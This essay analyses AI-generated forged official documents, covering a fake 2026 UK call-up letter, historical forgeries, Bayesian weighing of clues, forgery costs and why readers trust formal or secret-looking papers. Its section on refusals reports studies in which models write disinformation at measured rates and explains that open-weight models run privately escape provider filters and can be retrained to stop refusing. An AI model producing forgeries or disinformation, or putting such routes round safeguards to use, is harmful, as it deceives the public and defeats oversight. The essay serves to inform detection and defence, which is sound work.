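# AI-generated fake official documents: how they are made, believed, spread and exposed

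## What a forged official document claims, and what it is used for

A forged official document is one that someone passes off as the work of a government department, court, agency or office-holder that never issued it. People have forged such papers for about as long as anyone has kept records. In the fifteenth century the Italian humanist Lorenzo Valla proved that the Donation of Constantine, supposedly a fourth-century grant from the emperor to the pope, was a forgery. Language and image models can now write the text and draw the page cheaply. How much this adds to the danger of disinformation (falsehoods spread to deceive) depends on what a forger must make a reader believe, and on which parts of that job the models make easier.

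### A call-up letter from the Ministry of Defence

On 31 August 2026 an account on the social network X posted a picture of a letter headed with the London address of the UK Ministry of Defence. The poster wrote that it had come through his letterbox, although he had only been in the TA (the Territorial Army, a part-time volunteer force), and that was forty years ago. The letter, which ended with the name of the prime minister, Andy Burnham, recalled the recipient to service and told him to report to Aldershot by 31 October 2026 and deploy to Ukraine under Operation Interflex. It included a reference number, cited a section of an Act of Parliament, warned of penalties and offered to refund the bus fare if he produced receipts. It then admitted that budget cuts had left no money for training, so veterans should watch five war films, including *Zulu Dawn* and *Private Benjamin*, and get to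 know the Call of Duty video games.

Malashenko (2026) traced the picture for the fact-checking site Lead Stories in *Image Does NOT Show Real U.K. PM Andy Burnham's Order Deploying Veterans*. One of the earliest copies she found was posted the day before by a self-described "obvious satire account". That copy was addressed to Francis Michael Place and dated 17 May 2024, and according to its caption, a DHL courier had just delivered it. The 31 August copy no longer had the name or the date.

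There were several signs that the letter was forged. Its reference number dated from 2024, but Burnham took office on 20 July 2026. (Malashenko called 2024 the latest date in the letter, overlooking the October 2026 deadline, but the reference number still predates Burnham's term.) The number also had the prefix that the ministry uses for freedom of information requests, which the letter did not concern. Britain was using Operation Interflex, then four years old, to train Ukrainian soldiers, not to send British veterans to fight. The letter also referred to *Private Benjamin*, a comedy. No credible news outlet had reported a call-up.

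Still, a recall was conceivable in 2026. Forces News' *Strategic Reserve* explained that a new Armed Forces Act had lowered the threshold for recalling former personnel to "warlike preparations". According to the same article, former soldiers and RAF personnel remain liable for recall for 18 years, which would leave out a man whose part-time service ended forty years ago, but few readers on X would know that. Malashenko did not report that anyone had used AI to make the letter, and a word processor would have been enough.

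### Origin, content and route

Anyone who presents an official document to a reader makes three claims. The claim of origin is that a particular ministry, court or officer issued it. The claim of content is that what it states is true or, if it is an order, that the order is in force. The claim of route is about how the document got from the issuer to the reader, such as by post, from an official website or through a leak by a disgruntled clerk. In the Burnham letter, the claimed origin was the Ministry of Defence, and the claimed content was that Britain was sending old soldiers to fight in Ukraine. The claimed route was a courier in one caption and a letterbox in the next.

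The forger usually cares most about the content but seldom has to argue for it. A reader who accepts the origin and the route finds the content more credible without further evidence, because the reader assumes that the Ministry of Defence knows whether it is calling up veterans. This is borrowed authority, the trust that a reader gives a document because of the institution it appears to come from. It depends on both the origin and the route. The same news in a stranger's post, with no letter attached, would have been a rumour. A reader who saw the letter on the satire account, and noticed whose account it was, had every reason to take it as a joke, even though the letterhead was the same.

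Malashenko's checks undermined all three claims. The 2024 reference counted against the document's origin, the real purpose of Interflex against its content, and the satire account against its route. The satire account is the most damaging because no ministry issues orders through one, whereas the reference could be a clerical error and the different purpose could reflect a change in policy.

Courts also accept a document's stated origin largely on the basis of its form. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 902. Evidence That Is Self-Authenticating* (2014), a domestic public document needs no outside proof of authenticity to be admitted if it bears a signature and a seal "purporting to be" that of a public body. The other side may still dispute its authenticity once it is admitted. The advisory committee behind the original rule, which Congress enacted in 1975, reasoned that forgery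 is a crime and that "detection is fairly easy and certain". The second reason could stop being true.

In the ancient world, the place where a document was kept could authenticate it, as a seal can under Rule 902. *Diplomatics* (Duranti, 1989), an introduction to the scholarly study of how documents are formed and transmitted, describes a legal principle under which a document was authentic because it was kept in a designated temple, treasury or archive. People began presenting forgeries to the record offices, and in the sixth century Justinian's code introduced practical rules for recognising them. The forgers had seen that readers who trusted the place would not examine the document closely. They were faking what is now called custody, the record of who held a document between its creation and its publication, which investigators still ask for.

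### What counts as a forgery

Whether a document is genuine and whether its contents are true are separate questions. Duranti distinguishes three kinds of authenticity, which she holds are wholly independent. A document is legally authentic if a public authority has vouched for it, diplomatically authentic if its author wrote it according to the practice of its time and place and the competent person signed it, and historically authentic if what it reports is true. A birth certificate on which a clerk mistakenly wrote the wrong date is legally and diplomatically authentic but historically false. Medieval owners who had lost their land deeds to fire or war forged replacements that had counterfeit seals but accurately restated the original terms.

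She also distinguishes "authentic" documents, which have all the features that are supposed to make them authentic, from "genuine" ones, which really are what they purport to be. On this usage, a flawless forgery is authentic but not genuine. That sounds odd in ordinary English, but the distinction is useful here because a model can get the form of a ministry's letter right but can't make it a letter the ministry issued.

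A forged official document may be wholly fabricated, with no part produced by the supposed issuer, or it may be an altered leak, a genuine document that someone stole or leaked and then changed before publication. Duranti (2008), in *Archival Diplomatics of Digital Records*, divides the authenticity of a record into identity and integrity, roughly whether it is the record it is supposed to be and whether it is intact. A wholly fabricated document fails on identity, while an altered leak is mostly the document it is supposed to be but fails on integrity, which makes it awkward to deny. If someone inserts a paragraph into a stolen forty-page memo, the ministry has to acknowledge the rest of the memo to disown the paragraph, and a journalist who checks the names, dates and meetings will find that nearly all of them are right.

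People often discuss forgeries together with two kinds of genuine document that contain false information. In the first, a government issues false information by error or on purpose. In the second, officials fail to remove a language model's mistakes. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five occasions on which such mistakes, called hallucinations, embarrassed governments after AI-generated text or citations slipped into official or quasi-official documents. Both kinds of document come from the issuer they name, so proving their origin would not expose the false information and might make readers more likely to believe it.

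The Burnham letter shows that the maker's intention is a poor guide to what counts as a forged document. Its apparent author meant it as a joke, but the picture then circulated without the satire label and with a caption about a letterbox. Readers of that version saw a document that falsely named its issuer.

### Secrets and orders

Forgers use these documents in two main ways. Some pose as confidential papers and appear to reveal a secret. Others tell someone to do something.

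Some forged documents claim to reveal secrets and are aimed at the public. In September 2022, a website published what it called a leaked Ministry of Defence letter about Ukrainian troops failing at basic military skills. Lead Stories' *Leaked Letter Shows Clear Signs It Did Not Come From The Ministry* (2022) pointed to errors of grammar and terminology and judged the letter to be another falsified document in a campaign to disparage the training of Ukraine's forces. Calling the letter "leaked" explains why it appears on an obscure website and nowhere official, and gives readers a reason in advance to discount the ministry's denial.

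A few months later, a fake letter told British households hosting Ukrainian refugees to send male guests to an embassy. Full Fact's *Letter telling male Ukrainian refugees in UK to visit embassy is fake* noted a typing error in the headline, misplaced capital letters and a contact address that returned an error message when the fact-checkers wrote to it. The letter did not give the embassy's address. On 6 February 2023 the housing department said of fraudulent letters to hosts, apparently including this one, that "these are not from the Department". Check Your Fact's *Letter From British Government To Ukrainian Refugee Hosts Is Not Real* (2023) quoted the statement.

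Ordinary criminals also use forged documents that tell the reader to do something. In August 2026 the US consumer protection agency, the FTC, warned in *How to spot a postcard scam targeting veterans* (2026) of postcards offering extra benefits under a "Veterans Savings Program" that does not exist. The senders wanted personal and financial information. The cards urged recipients to call as soon as possible, or within five days, according to *Scammers Target Veterans in New Scheme* (Fraud.org staff, 2026).

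A false secret has to withstand public attention, possibly for weeks, from people who know what the real thing looks like, whereas a false order only has to convince one recipient until they obey it, which is why the five days matter. The order's delivery is also easier to fake, since people expect official letters in the post, but the order itself is easier to check because the recipient can ring the supposed issuer. A document can change from one use to the other as it spreads. The Burnham letter is written as an order, but hardly anyone who saw it on X was its addressee. To them, it seemed to reveal that the government had begun calling up pensioners.

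### The models

Three terms are enough to follow what AI adds. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. With further training it follows instructions, so a user can ask for a ministry memo or a court order and get one in the right register. An image model is trained on pictures paired with descriptions. Many image models start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture matching the request remains, and they can also edit an existing picture, for example to add a stamp or change a date. An open-weight model, of either sort, is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers set by training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately and retrain it. A company can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close the account when people use a model through its own service, but it cannot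 do these things when they run a copy on their own computers.

### Weighing a letter with Bayes's rule

Whether better-looking forgeries fool more people depends on how much looks ought to count, and Bayes's rule gives a way to work that out. In its odds form the rule is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a reader gives that a document is genuine rather than forged, before examining a particular feature of it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding that feature in a genuine document divided by the probability of finding it in a forged one. The posterior odds are the odds the reader should give after examining the feature.

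In an example with invented numbers, a stranger posts a picture of a recall letter bearing the ministry's correct address. For every genuine letter posted this way there are 50 forgeries, so the prior odds that the letter is genuine are 1 to 50. The address is correct on 98 per cent of genuine letters and 70 per cent of forgeries, which gives a likelihood ratio of 98/70, or 1.4. The correct address therefore raises the odds to about 1 to 36, and the probability that the letter is genuine from 2 per cent to a little under 3. If forgers improved until 98 per cent of them got the address right, the ratio would be 1 and the address would no longer help readers distinguish genuine letters from forgeries.

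Now the reader notices that the reference number is from the wrong year. Perhaps one genuine letter in 200 has such a mistake, compared with one forgery in five. That ratio of 1 to 40 lowers the odds to roughly 1 to 1,400. Mistakes can count for far more than correct details, so a tool that only removes mistakes still takes away some of the reader's best evidence.

Multiplying ratios like this is valid only if the features are independent of each other, both among genuine letters and among forged ones. Often they are not, because a forger who copies a real letter gets the address, the typeface and the layout of the reference number all at once. A reader who treats these credibility cues (features that readers take as signs of trustworthiness) as three separate confirmations counts one act of copying three times.

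The strength of such evidence also changes with circumstances. An invented citation used to be a strong sign that a supposed government report was fake, but it is a weaker sign now that some genuine reports contain them. An official denial is strong evidence that an order is fake, because a ministry that wanted veterans to report to Aldershot would have no reason to deny asking them to. A denial is much weaker evidence that an embarrassing leak is fake, because a government might also deny a real one.

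The prior odds can move even further. On 26 November 2026 the heads of the Royal Navy, the Army and the RAF published genuine letters to the Strategic Reserve, the former personnel whom the government may still recall. CNA's *Around 100,000 British defence veterans contacted amid ‘heightened threat’* (2026) called it the first such operation since the Cold War. Forces News' *Your country may need you to serve once again* reported an interview in which Defence Secretary Wes Streeting said that the government needed to know where its reservists were and what skills they had. Forces News' *What Strategic Reservists are being asked by their former heads of service* includes the full RAF letter, signed by the Chief of the Air Staff, Sir Harv Smyth. He told former personnel that they were still legally liable to be recalled and that any decision to recall them would have to clear "a very high bar".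 He told them to keep their contact details current but did not recall anyone.

For someone who left the RAF ten years ago and finds an RAF letter on the doormat that week, prior odds of 20 to 1 in favour of its being genuine might be reasonable. The correct address, with the same ratio of 1.4, raises them to 28 to 1. The picture on X also had the correct address, but it was still almost certainly false. A forger could exploit this, because a false letter asking veterans for personal details would now arrive among real ones that ask for much the same. A veteran could hardly treat an unusual means of delivery as proof of fraud either, because the ministry had no up-to-date address for about 45,000 of its roughly 95,000 reservists, according to a Times report cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Britain seeks to reconnect with 95,000 reservists*.

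## What language and image models changed in making a forgery

Forging a convincing official document takes several skills. The forger has to know how the agency writes, write fluently in its language, invent plausible detail and reproduce the layout and seals. A larger deception also needs supporting papers that agree with one another. The intelligence services of the Soviet bloc kept specialists for this work, and Ladislav Bittman, deputy chief of Czechoslovakia's disinformation department, described it in public after he defected to the West in 1968. Language and image models have made some of these tasks almost effortless, but others were already easy long before language models existed.

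### Style and language

Bittman considered official prose a serious obstacle. "American governmental language is very special to bureaucrats," he said in a 1985 interview, The Christian Science Monitor's *Tactic*. The Czechs and Soviets had hundreds of genuine Western documents, and by his account most of their forgeries were rewritten American originals. The forgers took a paper on some unrelated subject, kept its format and parts of its text, and inserted three or four incriminating paragraphs. That is closer to an altered leak than to a wholly fabricated document. (Bittman had been out of the service for seventeen years by then, so on recent practice he was speaking as an outside expert.)

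Forgers who had to write more of the text themselves made mistakes. The US State Department's *Soviet Active Measures* (1983) reproduced ten recent or recurring forgeries and pointed out their mistakes. A supposed American military memo used the British spelling "manoeuvre". A letter on the notepaper of a New Orleans recruitment firm mentioned "competent bodies", a literal translation of a Russian euphemism for the security services, and a false Pentagon press release called Brazil "Brazilia". The department had an interest in exposing Soviet forgeries, but readers can check mistakes like these without trusting it.

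A language model removes most of this difficulty. Someone who knows no English can get a memo in idiomatic, correctly spelled American English, and a large model has been trained on enough published memos, orders and reports to imitate the public style of most big government bodies. Private habits are harder to imitate. One of the better Soviet forgeries was a letter supposedly from General Alexander Haig, then NATO's commander, to its secretary general, Joseph Luns. The US State Department called its technical quality professional, but it began "Dear Joseph", and Haig always wrote "Dear Joe". A model would probably make the same mistake unless its training text or the forger's files included some of Haig's real letters.

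### Plausible detail

In the early experiment that people cite most often on this point, *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) used a very small model, a 117-million-parameter version of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-2. They trained it further for 23 hours on 1,000 articles from a security blog, 16,000 records of software flaws and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. Then they gave it the first sentence of a genuine threat report and let it write the rest, up to 500 words.

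Ten cybersecurity professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each labelled 56 samples true or false. Half the samples were fake. They accepted 220 of the 280 fakes as true (79 per cent) and 206 of the 280 genuine samples (74 per cent). Overall they were right 47.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. (The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8 per cent, but that is the 206 correctly accepted genuine samples divided by all 560 judgements.) The experts were slightly less likely to accept a genuine sample than a fake one, so their verdict of "true" was no evidence that a report was genuine (its likelihood ratio was 74/79, or 0.94).

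However, the experts were at a severe disadvantage because they weren't allowed to use a search engine. They also saw plain text with no layout or named source, and each fake opened with a real sentence. One of the published fakes describes APT41, a Chinese state hacking group, as Russian and based in Moscow, an error anyone could have corrected online in a minute. Ranade and colleagues showed that text in the right professional style can lead experts to accept false facts when they aren't allowed to check them. This matters because many readers don't check, but it doesn't show that the fakes would fool experts who could.

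Current models make fewer blunders about public facts, and some invent supporting detail without being asked. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked outlets. The three small Ministral models, from the French company Mistral, made the claim more harmful in 62 to 67 per cent of their responses, for example by adding consequences or citations that were not in the request. One model added a phrase about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons".

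Forgers do not always want invented detail. Models have made it easier to produce, but it is still risky for the forger because it can be checked. According to the US State Department, Soviet forgeries tended to avoid specific allegations that someone could disprove. An invented meeting with a date, a room and six named participants is more vivid than a vague one, but it can be disproved if any of the six was abroad that day.

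### Layout, seals and signatures

This part of the work once required craftsmanship. *A History of Forgery* describes how a British wartime unit, Station M, forged a letter from the head of the Italian airline LATI to its manager in Brazil. The unit made notepaper from a straw pulp normally found only in Europe, had counterfeiters copy the engraved letterhead from a genuine letter, and rebuilt an Olivetti typewriter to reproduce the flaws of the real secretary's machine. The account appears on a website that defends Alger Hiss, an American official convicted in 1950 partly on typewriter evidence, so the site's publishers have reason to stress that a typewriter can be faked.

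By the 1980s the photocopier had replaced most of that labour. Forgers pasted a real letterhead and a real signature around a false text and distributed only copies, which hid the joins. Bittman's service took American diplomats' signatures from Christmas cards, according to his New York Times obituary, *Lawrence Martin-Bittman, 87, Master of Disinformation, Dies*. For one forgery in the State Department's collection, the forger took a genuine sales letter from the aircraft maker Northrop and changed only the addressee, to the commander of the South African Air Force.

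Most of the remaining errors came from what the forger didn't know. One forged Pentagon paper had an oversized seal and the ZIP code of the government's printing office. A forged army memo gave a three-digit military post office number when all the real ones had five digits. An image model can reproduce a seal at the right size if it has a good example to copy, but it can't reliably produce the correct postcode for a particular office unless someone has published it.

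Image models make editing cleaner. Software that looks for tampering often relies on sharp edges and other local irregularities left when someone pastes part of one image into another. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI editing can remove these irregularities. Recent models can also generate the whole document image at once.

Identity documents are much harder to forge than letters. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested a range of open and commercial image models and inspected the results as a forensic examiner would. Documents generated from scratch had garbled lettering and looked too clean, and several models put bears on Californian driving licences. He then gave ten models a clean template to place in a realistic photograph. They kept the overall layout but smoothed the security patterns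 and deformed small letters. When he asked models to replace only the portrait, they altered the texture of the entire document.

Vinogradov concludes that people may have overestimated the risk of forgeries that would survive forensic examination. His evidence is a set of examples judged by one person, with no error rates and no blind comparison with genuine documents. Some of the models he tried, such as Stable Diffusion 2, were several years old. He also warns that blur, compression and low resolution hide the features an examiner needs.

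That warning matters more for official letters than for passports. A ministry memo is printed on ordinary paper, with no hologram or laser-engraved portrait, and most readers will see only a compressed picture of it on a phone. The weaknesses that Vinogradov found therefore hardly apply.

Even commercial sellers of fake identity documents may not have relied on image models for the difficult parts. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) profiles Yuriy Nazarenko, who created OnlyFake, a site that sold realistic fake IDs it advertised as AI-generated. Based on publicly circulating samples, Vinogradov thought OnlyFake more likely filled in ready-made templates and used AI for extras such as portraits and signatures. He had firmer evidence for VerifTools, a similar service, because its image files contained traces of standard editing software.

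### Papers that agree with one another

A single document is easy to dismiss, so forgers have sometimes produced a series. The CIA's *Psywar By Forgery* describes facsimiles of supposed American cables that the Indian weekly *Blitz* published after a riot at the US embassy in Taipei on 24 May 1957. In September, before printing the cables, *Blitz* reported rumours that the ambassador might lose his job because the rioters had got hold of secret papers. The cables therefore had to fit one another, the real riot and the rumours *Blitz* had already reported.

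A human team doing this needs someone to keep track of who knew what, and when. A language model can work from a shared chronology and write hundreds of emails, minutes and cover notes around it, in different voices. Models have probably changed this task more than any other part of forgery, because previously few people outside a state service could afford the labour.

A large set also gives an investigator more to check. Suppose one paper in a hundred contains a slip that an outsider could prove, and the slips are independent. A set of 1,000 papers would then contain ten such papers on average, and the chance that it contained none would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. To have an even chance of producing a set with no slips, the forger would have to get the rate below one in 1,400 papers.

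### What the models do not supply

A model cannot supply facts that are neither public nor in the forger's possession. It can write convincing minutes of a cabinet committee, but an insider would know whether the committee met that day and who was absent. A forger who has stolen genuine files can draw on them for such details, which suggests that intelligence services and hackers gain more from these tools than amateurs do.

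Registry numbers pose a similar difficulty. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a verification system that checks, among other things, whether a document's issue date was an official working day in the issuing country and whether its number is unique in the database. A forger can find a working day on a public calendar. The number is harder to get right, because a copied number already belongs to another document and an invented one has no entry in the issuer's register. The forged Pentagon press release apparently used a number that was already taken, since the genuine release 217-82 announced contract awards.

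A model also cannot produce the original file, with its history on the issuer's own computers. In 1985 Bittman advised being wary of any document that is not an original, which he called "the first suspicious signal". Today's equivalent of a photocopy is a screenshot. The signal is weaker than it was, because whistleblowers also send screenshots, sometimes to protect themselves. But someone who has the file can usually show more of it when asked.

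The last thing a forger still lacks is a credible source. Soviet forgeries usually arrived by post with no return address or a false one, often with a covering letter from an anonymous sender who expressed outrage and said that signing would endanger his life or position. A model can write that letter very well and answer a reporter's emails afterwards, but it can't give the sender a ministry job that the reporter could confirm.

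### What a forgery costs

A rough calculation, using assumed figures throughout, shows where the savings are. Skilled labour costs $50 an hour. A two-page memo has about 1,000 words, or 1,300 tokens (the words and pieces of words that companies bill for), but drafts and the model's intermediate reasoning bring the output to 20,000 tokens. At $30 per million tokens, that costs 60 cents. Generating images and having the model repeatedly read a shared chronology bring the computing cost to about $2 a document.

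The memo takes 12 hours by hand, eight for research and writing and four for layout. With models it takes four hours, three of them spent checking names, dates and procedure. In the set of 1,000 two-page papers, each paper takes five hours by hand, because the forger can reuse research and layouts. With models, the whole set takes 40 hours to plan, plus the time the forger spends checking.

| Job | Human hours | Labour | Computing | Total |
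|---|---|---|---|---|
| One memo, by hand | 12 | $600 | none | $600 |
| One memo, with models | 4 | $200 | $2 | $202 |
| 1,000 papers, by hand | 5,000 | $250,000 | none | $250,000 |
| 1,000 papers, with models, 15 minutes' checking each | 290 | $14,500 | $2,000 | $16,500 |
| 1,000 papers, with models, 3 hours' checking each | 3,040 | $152,000 | $2,000 | $154,000 |

The single memo costs a third as much to make with AI, and almost all of the remaining cost is human time. The $400 saving is trivial for a government that wants one good forgery. The large set costs a fifteenth as much if the forger checks it lightly, but more than half as much if every paper gets the same care as the memo. The price of computing hardly matters. If it were ten times higher, the lightly checked set would cost $34,500, still about a seventh of the cost of the handmade one.

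So the models reduce costs most for a forger who wants many documents and can tolerate mistakes. Whether cheaper forgeries do more harm depends on who reads and spreads them. The table also leaves out the cost of stealing real files or finding a credible intermediary, which models have not obviously reduced.

### Will the models refuse?

The big commercial providers forbid fraud and deceptive impersonation in their terms of use and train their models to refuse some requests. These rules are hard to apply to government memos, because civil servants, novelists and people who run training exercises have honest reasons to want a realistic one. The text becomes a forgery only when someone passes it off as real, which usually happens after it has left the provider's service.

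Some researchers assume that models will refuse to forge documents. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of models that decline to help people get round unjust rules, excludes every case that involves forged documents, on the ground that forgery is "a categorical red-line for language models". The researchers did not measure how often models refuse such requests.

Tests of political disinformation come closest to such a measurement. Before the 2024 US election, Schlicht (2024), in *Evaluating the propensity of generative AI for producing harmful disinformation*, tested Copilot, Gemini and GPT-4o on 50 false claims. When asked directly whether a claim was true, the chatbots rejected it or declined to answer in 149 of 150 cases. Schlicht then asked them to write news-style articles asserting the same claims while playing one of four roles, ranging from a fiction writer to a member of a Russian troll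 farm. GPT-4o produced harmful disinformation most often. The models could evidently identify the claims as false, but did not reliably refuse to write the articles.

In *InfoOps Bench*, a larger and more recent study from July 2026, Quelle and colleagues gave each claim to every model in four wordings, from a plain request for a post to one that cast the model as a news influencer or campaigner. They counted a model as complying if its post repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 9 per cent of the time, the open-weight Kimi K3 25 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 45 per cent, Gemini 3.6 Flash 64 per cent and Ministral 14B 91 per cent. NATO StratCom COE's earlier comparison, *Beyond Spam Bots*, also found large differences between providers, with models from Anthropic and OpenAI the most resistant.

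Newer models can be less strict than older ones. Claude Opus 5 complied in 13 per cent of cases, compared with about 3 per cent for its predecessor. Across the models, a plain request worked better than elaborate deception.

Low compliance can also reflect a model's general tendency to avoid writing about politics. When the researchers asked for posts about 50 harmless facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, Haiku complied only 70 per cent of the time. The requests were all in English. Another language model scored the responses, and its scores matched those of human judges on 92 per cent of responses.

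The rates for forged documents such as ministry memos could be higher or lower than those for social media posts. A model might flag a request that names a real department but not a request for a dull memo with one false sentence.

Image tools appear to be more permissive. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran disinformation tests from the spring in October, using six image generators, and found real safety improvements at only one company. The same month, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* reported that OpenAI's new image tool produced false images about candidates in the US midterm elections in 80 per cent of attempts.

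In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* found that ChatGPT's image tool readily made fake front pages of real newspapers, with false stories about European leaders. That is close to forging an official document, because readers trust a front page for its masthead much as they trust a memo for its letterhead. NewsGuard sells safety services to AI companies, so it benefits when such tests find problems.

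A forger who runs an open-weight model privately escapes the providers' rules, and such models are now nearly as good as the best commercial ones. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* (2026). Few people own the hardware to run it, because it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte per parameter. But a forger does not need a model that large to write a two-page memo. Ministral 14B, also open-weight, needs about 7 gigabytes at the same compression, which a gaming computer can hold. It was the most compliant model in the test.

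For open-weight models, the measured refusal rates probably overstate the obstacle to a determined forger. Quelle and colleagues accessed every model through an online service. On a separate set of 200 requests critical of China, Moonshot's filter blocked 55 before Kimi K3 could answer. Someone running a private copy would not encounter that filter and could also retrain the model until it stops refusing.

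## Why readers believe documents that look official

Copying a ministry's style and crest helps a forger only to the extent that these features influence readers. Psychologists have studied this influence since the early days of the web, though mostly with genuine websites, letters and policy papers. Computer scientists have recently begun testing language models too, because people increasingly use chatbots to read documents for them.

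### Judging without checking

Few people who see a picture of a letter on a phone will check it, and theories of online credibility try to explain how they judge it anyway. The Stanford psychologist B. J. Fogg split the process into two steps. A reader has to notice a feature, and then has to interpret it as a good or bad sign. He treated the result as a product:

effect on credibility = prominence × interpretation

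Prominence is how likely the reader is to notice a feature, and interpretation is the positive or negative value the reader gives it. If either is zero, the feature has no effect, however revealing it is.

The Burnham letter prominently displayed the ministry's address, which nearly everyone would take as a sign that it was real. The prefix on its reference number strongly suggested a fake, because the ministry uses that prefix for freedom of information requests, but most readers did not know this. A forger who wants to fool the public therefore only needs to get right the few features the public looks at. A fact-checker can still expose the letter because she pays attention to features that other people skip.

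S. Shyam Sundar, who studies communication and technology, named his MAIN model after four properties of digital media that set off quick judgements: modality, agency, interactivity and navigability. Modality is the form of the message. People tend to trust what they can see more than what someone describes to them, so a photograph of a letter has an advantage over a post containing the same words. Agency is the apparent source of the message, which a letterhead shows before the reader reaches the first sentence. Interactivity and navigability matter less for a still picture of a page.

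Miriam Metzger and Andrew Flanagin identified several rules of thumb from internet users' discussions of how they decide what to trust. People trust names they recognise, things that others recommend and claims that appear in several places. They more readily believe claims that agree with their own views, and they become suspicious when a page seems to be selling something or isn't what they expected. A fake letter from the Ministry of Defence satisfies most of these rules because readers recognise the name and the letter isn't selling anything. Bad grammar could still make readers suspicious because they don't expect it in a government letter, but a language model can remove those errors.

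In a large study by Fogg's group at Stanford, people compared the credibility of live websites and explained their judgements. They mentioned the look of the design more often than anything else. These are self-reports, and people may credit design for judgements they reached in other ways because it is easy to comment on. Changing the design and observing what people do gives better evidence, and researchers have done this in a good experiment with government letters.

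### Formal letters

For *The Formality Effect* (2023), Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues sent real government letters in formal and informal versions and counted the responses. The formal design used black type in a standard font with no picture apart from a logo, and the formal wording used impersonal or more complex sentences. They first checked online, with 688 people, that readers recognise both. The formal design raised a letter's perceived formality by 0.41 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), the formal wording by 0.24 and the two together by 0.85. The combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects, which helps forgers because they now have tools to produce both the design and the wording.

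Three field experiments followed, in which chance decided who got which version.

| Request | Letters | What differed | Response to the informal letter | Gain from the formal letter (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register a business as local, minority-owned or woman-owned | 10,000 | Wording, length and design | 7.3% | 1.9 points (0.8 to 2.9) |
| Join a city ambulance scheme | 35,172 | Mainly design | 1.8% | 0.8 points (0.5 to 1.1) |
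| Visit a web page about a Californian tax credit | 20,000 | Design only | 2.8% | 0.8 points (0.3 to 1.3) |

The formal letters drew between 25 and 45 per cent more responses, which amounted to one extra response for every 53 letters to businesses and one for every 125 in the other two experiments. When Linos and colleagues showed the three pairs of letters to 351 academics and practitioners, no more than 16 per cent picked the formal version as the more effective in any pair.

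Something other than formality could explain the results of the business and ambulance experiments. The informal letter to businesses had a red box around the request and an exclamation mark after "Good luck in the new year". The informal ambulance letter looked like a flyer, with a picture and coloured graphics, and some recipients may have thrown it away as advertising. The researchers could not tell whether people had read the letters. The tax experiment is a better test of formality because both versions used identical words, although the informal one also had banners and coloured boxes. The formal version led more people to visit a web page, but apparently did not lead more of them to claim the credit. The experiment was part of a larger series of mailings, none of which had a meaningful effect on the number of claims.

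To find out why the formal letters worked, the researchers showed 1,189 online participants one letter each. About 73 per cent of those who saw a formal version thought it came from the government, compared with 52 per cent of those who saw an informal one. On five-point scales, formal letters scored higher for the source's credibility (4.23 against 3.88) and the stated likelihood of acting on the letter (3.60 against 2.94), and lower for suspicion of a scam (2.03 against 2.29). A rough conversion from the published test statistics puts these differences at 0.37 standard deviations for credibility, 0.48 for acting and 0.23 for suspicion. Formality seems to have increased people's willingness to act considerably more than it reduced their suspicion of a scam.

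Expectations are one likely reason. Another 584 people, asked to imagine a letter from a government, a charity or a company, expected the government's to be the most formal. They also thought a government's request was more important to answer and more likely to have consequences if ignored. A forger who copies that formality benefits from all of these expectations. Recipients understood the formal letters as well as the informal ones, so they weren't simply deferring to something they couldn't follow.

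In *A Comment on "The formality effect"*, Arispe and Marino Fages (2025) reran the analysis on the same data and got the same main results. That makes a calculation error unlikely, though it can't show that the results would hold with new letters and new readers. They also found that men were less likely than women to see the formal letters as formal, yet formality did more to make men say they would act than it did for women.

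These experiments used only real letters. Nearly half the people who saw an informal one failed to recognise it as a government letter, and formality corrected some of those mistakes. The experiments can't show whether formality raises belief in forged letters by the same amount. If it does, readers accept more real and more forged letters without getting better at telling them apart. The experiments also covered only letters sent by post from city and state bodies in the United States. Linos and colleagues think the effect could be smaller where people trust their government more, because any official letter might seem credible there however it looked.

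### The secrecy heuristic

A forged leak, unlike an ordinary letter, has a stamp or heading that marks it as secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on whether people think better of information because it is secret. The researchers call this tendency the secrecy heuristic, using psychologists' word for a rule of thumb.

In the first experiment people weighed hypothetical foreign policy recommendations, and they gave more weight to information described as secret than to information described as public. The second used real papers from 1995, one by the State Department and one by the National Security Council. The papers disagreed about whether the United States should step in to stop a sale of fighter jets, which Roggeveen (2013), in *Want your report to be read and believed?*, identifies as a sale by Belarus to Peru. The State Department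 was for intervening and the Council against. Chance decided which of the two papers each participant would hear had been classified. Most participants judged whichever one that was to be the more accurate and better reasoned, according to the researchers' own account in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*

In the third experiment, all participants read the same 1978 National Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Some were told that the memo had been secret and others that it had always been public. Those who thought it had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate, and thought the Council's decisions wiser.

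Only the label changed, and it had a modest effect. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports that in the second experiment, information labelled secret received an average rating of 7.46 on a scale from 1 to 11, compared with 6.93 for information labelled public. Both averages are above the middle of the scale, so people thought fairly well of the papers under either label.

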